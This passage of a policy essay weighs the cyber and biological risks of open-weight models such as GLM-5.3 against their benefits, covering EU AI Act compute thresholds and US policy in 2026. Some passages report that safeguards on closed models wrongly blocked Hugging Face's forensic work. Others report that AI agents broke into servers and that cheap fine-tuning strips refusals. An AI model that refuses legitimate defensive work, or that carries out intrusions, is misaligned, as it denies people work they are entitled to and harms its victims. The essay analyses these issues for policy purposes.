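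The open models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if more runs bring more success, and V4-Pro usually stalled early. Price is a better guide on short tasks that both models being compared solved every time. These cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 compared with $15.17 with Opus 4.6, and $0.28 with V4-Pro compared with $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

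### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a particular ability, defenders can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Once an open model catches up, attackers can use that ability without a provider's supervision.

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are the clearest example so far of defenders getting a temporary head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar scores on ExploitBench. When AISI measured GLM-5.2's lag, it warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated at least the part of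 that jump that ExploitBench measures.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a fix and users install it. The fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Firefox is open source, so its security fixes can become public before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the organisation's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, the preparation time is the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, regardless of how many months GLM-5.3 trails the frontier. Mozilla and other developers can shorten that gap, so the finding is both a warning and an answer to Kapoor's fifth step.

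The published lag also overstates how long everyone outside the programme for trusted defenders had to prepare. A hospital's IT department, for example, couldn't use Mythos Preview in April. In June, Saxe argued that this policy was backwards, because Anthropic's model ran on servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock, while anyone could run GLM-5.2 unobserved on eight graphics cards in a warehouse. He wanted defenders to have the best closed models even if some attackers also got access.

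### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, three weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a group of American technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. The copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Much of the letter is a business argument that open weights let firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task or depending on a single provider.

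The letter argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that open models let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards, while a few closed models are single points of failure that attackers can breach and that can fail in ways outsiders never see. The signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

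Many signatories of the letter sell open models, or the chips and hosting to run them, so they have as much at stake commercially as Anthropic does. They also don't all draw the same conclusion about cyber. OpenAI signed the letter, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.

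In a reply published by Anthropic a few days after the letter, Dario Amodei agrees with more of it than the press coverage suggested. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He thinks keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead asks for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from startups and universities.

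The disagreement is about whether wide access favours defence. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attack, and gives an example from biology. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, an attacker could finish long before a defender who has the same model.

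Software differs from biology in ways that help the defender. A maintainer can scan code before publishing it, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. The advantage disappears where people install fixes late or can't install them at all, as with old industrial equipment. Defenders also have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. So the letter's argument probably holds better for a browser with a large security team than for a small firm that hasn't updated its server in two years. Neither the letter nor the reply distinguishes between these cases.

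### What has happened outside the tests

The strongest example in support of the letter came from Hugging Face. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its servers. Hugging Face wanted to use leading closed models to work out what the attackers' programs had done, but the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attempt to build an exploit and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

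This supports two of the letter's claims, because a closed company's models had carried out the attack and other closed companies' safeguards then hindered the response. It is weaker support for publishing every model's weights, because a provider could approve an organisation like Hugging Face in advance and relax the safeguards for its security staff. Z.ai did something similar for its partners during the two-week delay. But a victim under attack can't wait for approval, and the smaller defenders that Z.ai says it wants to help would be approved last.

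Evidence of attackers using open-weight models is harder to find. In the week of GLM-5.3's launch, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. An open-source agent can still send its requests to a closed model, so the finding doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model.

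The best-documented cases involve closed models. Saxe points to Anthropic's own reports of criminals and of a spying campaign that used Claude to carry out much of an intrusion. Anthropic could write those reports because it keeps records of what its customers do. CBS News likewise reports that Anthropic detected misuse of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development, then banned the accounts. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server leaves no such record with Z.ai. A count of known incidents will therefore make closed models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are.

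Saxe thinks these records also deterred people. Until GLM-5.2, a criminal who used a capable model had to accept that investigators might later read everything he had asked it. Being able to avoid that scrutiny creates a marginal risk that no test of exploits can measure, because the risk would exist even if the open model were no better than the closed one. Saxe predicted that a black market in private access to open models would emerge, and that attackers would begin to use these models seriously before the end of 2026. He offered no evidence that this had started.

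On the framework's fourth step, there is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do things earlier open models couldn't, but almost none about how many more break-ins have resulted. The most important assumption is how many attackers lacked only these capabilities. Saxe says that most of the criminal ecosystem isn't held back by any one task. He thinks private AI agents could transform it deeply by helping with many tasks at once, from writing malware to keeping up conversations with fraud victims. An effect spread across so many tasks would be hard to trace to any one release.

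### The trial with biology novices

For Amodei's biology example, there is one experiment of the kind Kapoor and colleagues ask for. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for the work of producing a virus.

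The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better in four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

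That range is consistent with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that more than doubles their chances. The whole trial had only nine successes, so the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The trial is still evidence against the strong claim that a 2025 chatbot would let most beginners do this work, since about 95% of the participants who had one failed.

The trial can't show what the much stronger models of 2026 would do, or how much any of them would help a trained biologist or a well-funded group. Its participants also had limited time and did not intend harm. A determined person might persist for years, and would need to do much that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention. The trial also did not cover the defender's side of Amodei's comparison, the years it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine.

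## Who answers for a modified model: the European threshold and the American debate

A company that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 and sells the result in Europe is very unlikely to take on the duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties would normally apply to the company only if its fine-tuning used more than a third as much computation as Z.ai used to train the original model. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Its government spent much of 2026 debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and has so far imposed few restrictions.

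### Two marks on one scale

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build with them. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low enough that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens exceeds it, since the training takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

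The provider, normally the developer that puts the model on the European market, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $20 million at Olmo 3's efficiency and prices. The European Commission's page *Article 51* explains that the Act presumes a model above this threshold to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

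Open-source releases get a partial exemption. A developer that publishes the weights and a description of the model under a free licence doesn't have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the exemption excludes models with systemic risk and models whose licences require payment for commercial use. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use by companies of any size. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro to sign an agreement, which might disqualify that model. If the earlier guess of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for K3 is about right, the exclusion for systemic risk would rule out the exemption anyway.

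The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The upper threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the figure given on the Commission's page on Article 51. That page also directs readers to information about the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law.

### A third of the original computation

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of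 the computation used to train the original model.

By the earlier estimate, pretraining GLM-5, the first model in Z.ai's series, took 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $4.6 million of computing at Olmo 3's rates. A small team would more likely train a LoRA adapter on something like Alpaca's 10 million tokens. LoRA skips about a third of the arithmetic and GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, so this takes roughly

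4 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is 1.4 million times too little to make the team a provider. Even with half a billion tokens, as in Tülu 3, it would fall short by a factor of about 28,000. To reach the threshold by full fine-tuning, a team would need 9.5 trillion tokens, a third of GLM-5's whole training set.

The European Commission intended modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The exemption spares thousands of people who publish a fine-tuned model from paperwork they could hardly complete, since they don't know what data the original developer, such as Z.ai, trained on. Modifiers who do become providers have to document only their own changes, unless the original model poses a systemic risk. In that case they take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines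 for GPAI Models*.

But the size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a few thousand dollars would remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. Spending $3,000 entirely on computing would buy about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals without anyone noticing. In either case, these rules do not require the modifier to test the modified copy, though the modifier may have other duties. For example, if it turns the model into a tool for screening job applicants, the Act's rules for high-risk products will cover the tool when they take effect.

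The threshold also misses large gains in ability. DeepSeek's reasoning stage took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3, so an outside company that had turned V3 into R1 would not have become R1's provider. The rule doesn't apply when Z.ai trains one of its own models further, but Z.ai remains answerable for the result. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, however much it adds.

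A modifier who doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about one-seventieth of the threshold for GLM-5. Reaching it would cost about $67,000 at Olmo 3's rates, which a well-funded startup could spend on a single project. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore leave modifiers with duties they would not otherwise have.

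### What computation fails to measure

GLM-5's pretraining also used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. GLM-5.2 has the same dimensions, so pretraining the base model it shares with GLM-5.3 probably did too. The Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of training data, and Z.ai hasn't published the compute used for either. Together they would have to use about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half as much as pretraining, to bring the total above 10²⁵. That is possible, but R1 and Olmo 3 used far less compute for these steps relative to pretraining.

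| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Relative to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | below |
| GLM-5 (pretraining only) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | below |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | just above |
| Kimi K3 (a guess) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | above |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | well above |

Llama 3.1 is the oldest of these and performed no better than DeepSeek-V3, which used less than a tenth of the computation. GLM-5.3 had the same score as K3 on the Intelligence Index and seems to have been much better at attacking software. A regulator who relied only on the table would examine Llama and might overlook GLM-5.3.

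This will probably get worse. Better algorithms and distillation keep reducing the computation a developer needs for a given ability, so models below any fixed compute threshold become more capable every year.

The best defence of computation thresholds is that they are meant to select models for a closer look before anyone can test them, not to measure danger. A developer has to book its chips months ahead, so, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, the Act expects providers to know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. Nobody can know a model's benchmark scores that early. Computation is also simple to calculate. An annex to the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) offers one method based on the hardware used and another based on the model's architecture. Benchmark scores, by contrast, can move by several points when testers change the software around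 the model.

A computation threshold also protects small teams better than a vaguer test would. A team that can't spend millions of dollars on a training run can be nearly certain, without consulting a lawyer, that it won't reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

These are good arguments for the 10²⁵ mark as a first filter, provided the Commission uses its power to designate models below it. The Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the technology advances. The arguments are weaker for the modifier rule, because a modifier's ability to spend $4.6 million has little to do with whether its model will still refuse a dangerous request. A better rule might require anyone who offers a modified model to many users to repeat a short set of safety tests, whatever the training cost.

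China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed broader criteria for its export controls. The draft, published in October 2026, covers models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models ranked among the world's top ten (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). If any one of these is enough, the controls would cover K3 because of its size, but GLM-5.3 only while it ranked in the top ten. Ranking comes closer to measuring ability than compute or size does, but a developer can't know a model's rank before finishing it, and the model may lose that rank a month later.

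### The American course in 2026

The American government's first move in this year's debate concerned closed models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme to test advanced models before release. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), developers may give the government access for up to 30 days, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber skills. The order therefore selects models by ability rather than computation. It also rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement.

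Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The department already had this control over closed models, but it could not have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

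After Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, officials returned to ideas that the administration had rejected the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four. The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, or use its powers over supply chains. Security agencies could publish a warning. The president could require American hosts of Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, adds sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. After objections from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft, the administration turned instead to making American models more competitive.

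On 4 August the White House told the leading American companies that it wouldn't test open-weight models under the June scheme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so both accounts rely on people who had seen it or attended the meeting.

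The exemption had a limited effect because Chinese companies were never likely to volunteer for tests by the American government, and the government can download an open-weight model and test it without asking. CAISI did this with GLM-5.3 in September, but it could not test the model before release, when a bad result might still have changed the developer's plans.

Congress has mostly tried to reduce demand for Chinese models. In September lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that American companies use Chinese models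 widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The report's main recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, are to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

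The administration has discussed a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use a Chinese model, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The report adds that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

A wider law may come from the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won both chambers in November and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. They mention no provision for open weights, and any bill that hasn't passed by early January will have to start again.

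### Three positions

Opponents of special rules for open weights can point out that a rule binds only the developers who obey it. If the American government required approval for each release, American companies would publish fewer models while Z.ai carried on, and small teams would depend even more on Chinese models. Fraud and hacking are also already crimes, whatever the tool. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross added that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is an exaggeration, but a list of dangerous abilities written before Mythos Preview would have needed revision within months. But prosecution comes only after the harm, and only if investigators can find who did it.

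Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This has the great advantage of directly measuring capabilities that the computation thresholds miss. Tests revealed GLM-5.3's skill at attacking browsers, for example, which neither its size nor a general index would have predicted. For an open-weight model, the testers would also have to examine what a modified copy could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because modification may remove the model's refusals. Few governments could do this for every release. Someone also has to run the tests and decide what counts as a failure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent body modelled on the one that regulates American brokers, which would give the companies a significant say. A startup might reasonably worry about being regulated by a body that includes its largest competitors.

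Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model at once and keeping it closed for good. Defenders use the model first and repair what they can, and everyone else gets the weights later. Z.ai did this voluntarily for two weeks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a more permanent arrangement. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against distillation and security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Small teams would benefit more from this than from most of the other proposals, since they could plan around the releases. But a delay is useful only until a rival publishes a similar model, which may happen soon given the lag of about half a year in cyber skills.

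### Does restriction concentrate power?

The most serious objection to restricting open weights is that it would concentrate control of powerful models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would leave a few companies and governments with full access to these models, and everyone else with only the products they chose to offer. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the models and to defend themselves against the models' owners.

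Some events in 2026 support him. The Commerce Department's letter cut off most of the world from Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, without a public rule. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called the leading closed laboratories a duopoly and accused them of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The House committees' proposals would hurt that competition but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

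The counterargument is that publishing weights spreads access but not control. Moonshot alone decides whether to release its next model, and very few of the people who can download K3 can afford the servers to run it. Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues argue for putting democratic governance ahead of wider access. Their argument applies here too, since a company that publishes the weights has already decided to release the model on behalf of everyone it affects. Attacks can also concentrate power, because if a release helped criminals more than hospitals, small, badly defended organisations would lose power first.

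Howard's argument is strong against a ban or a licence that only large companies could obtain, but much weaker against a requirement to test models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, because the companies that can pay for such training are already powerful. Amodei's proposal exempts weaker models for this reason. The threshold for testing would have to stay well above what startups and universities can build. As the price of a given ability falls, somebody would have to keep raising the threshold or accept that the tests will apply to smaller and smaller teams.

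### Copies already made, and models made abroad

No government can recall GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright American ban as nearly impossible to enforce. Governments can still regulate companies that openly use or host a model. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, and an American agency can bar its contractors from running particular models, but neither measure would stop a criminal from running one on a rented server.

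Hosting rules would affect the largest models most. Most people can use K3 only through a host, and a cloud company would probably obey a ban. GLM-5.3 can run on a single server, and the smallest models distilled from R1 can run on a laptop or phone. Restricting hosts would therefore push users towards smaller models or hosts in other countries.

Only the developer's own government can reliably stop a release before it happens. China's draft controls would give Beijing that power over China's strongest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register covered exports since 16 October, while the ministry considers the final rules. It remains unclear what counts as exporting a model, since models aren't shipped like physical goods. The interim rule didn't prevent Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

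The United States has more influence over the chips used to make the next model. In November the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators who already provide such services need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans expected the rule to delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Another person, familiar with Moonshot, said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the rule to affect pretraining most, while measures against distillation affect post-training sooner. The delay would give defenders more time to prepare for the next GLM or Kimi. Small teams would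 also wait longer for a better base model, unless an American developer published one first.
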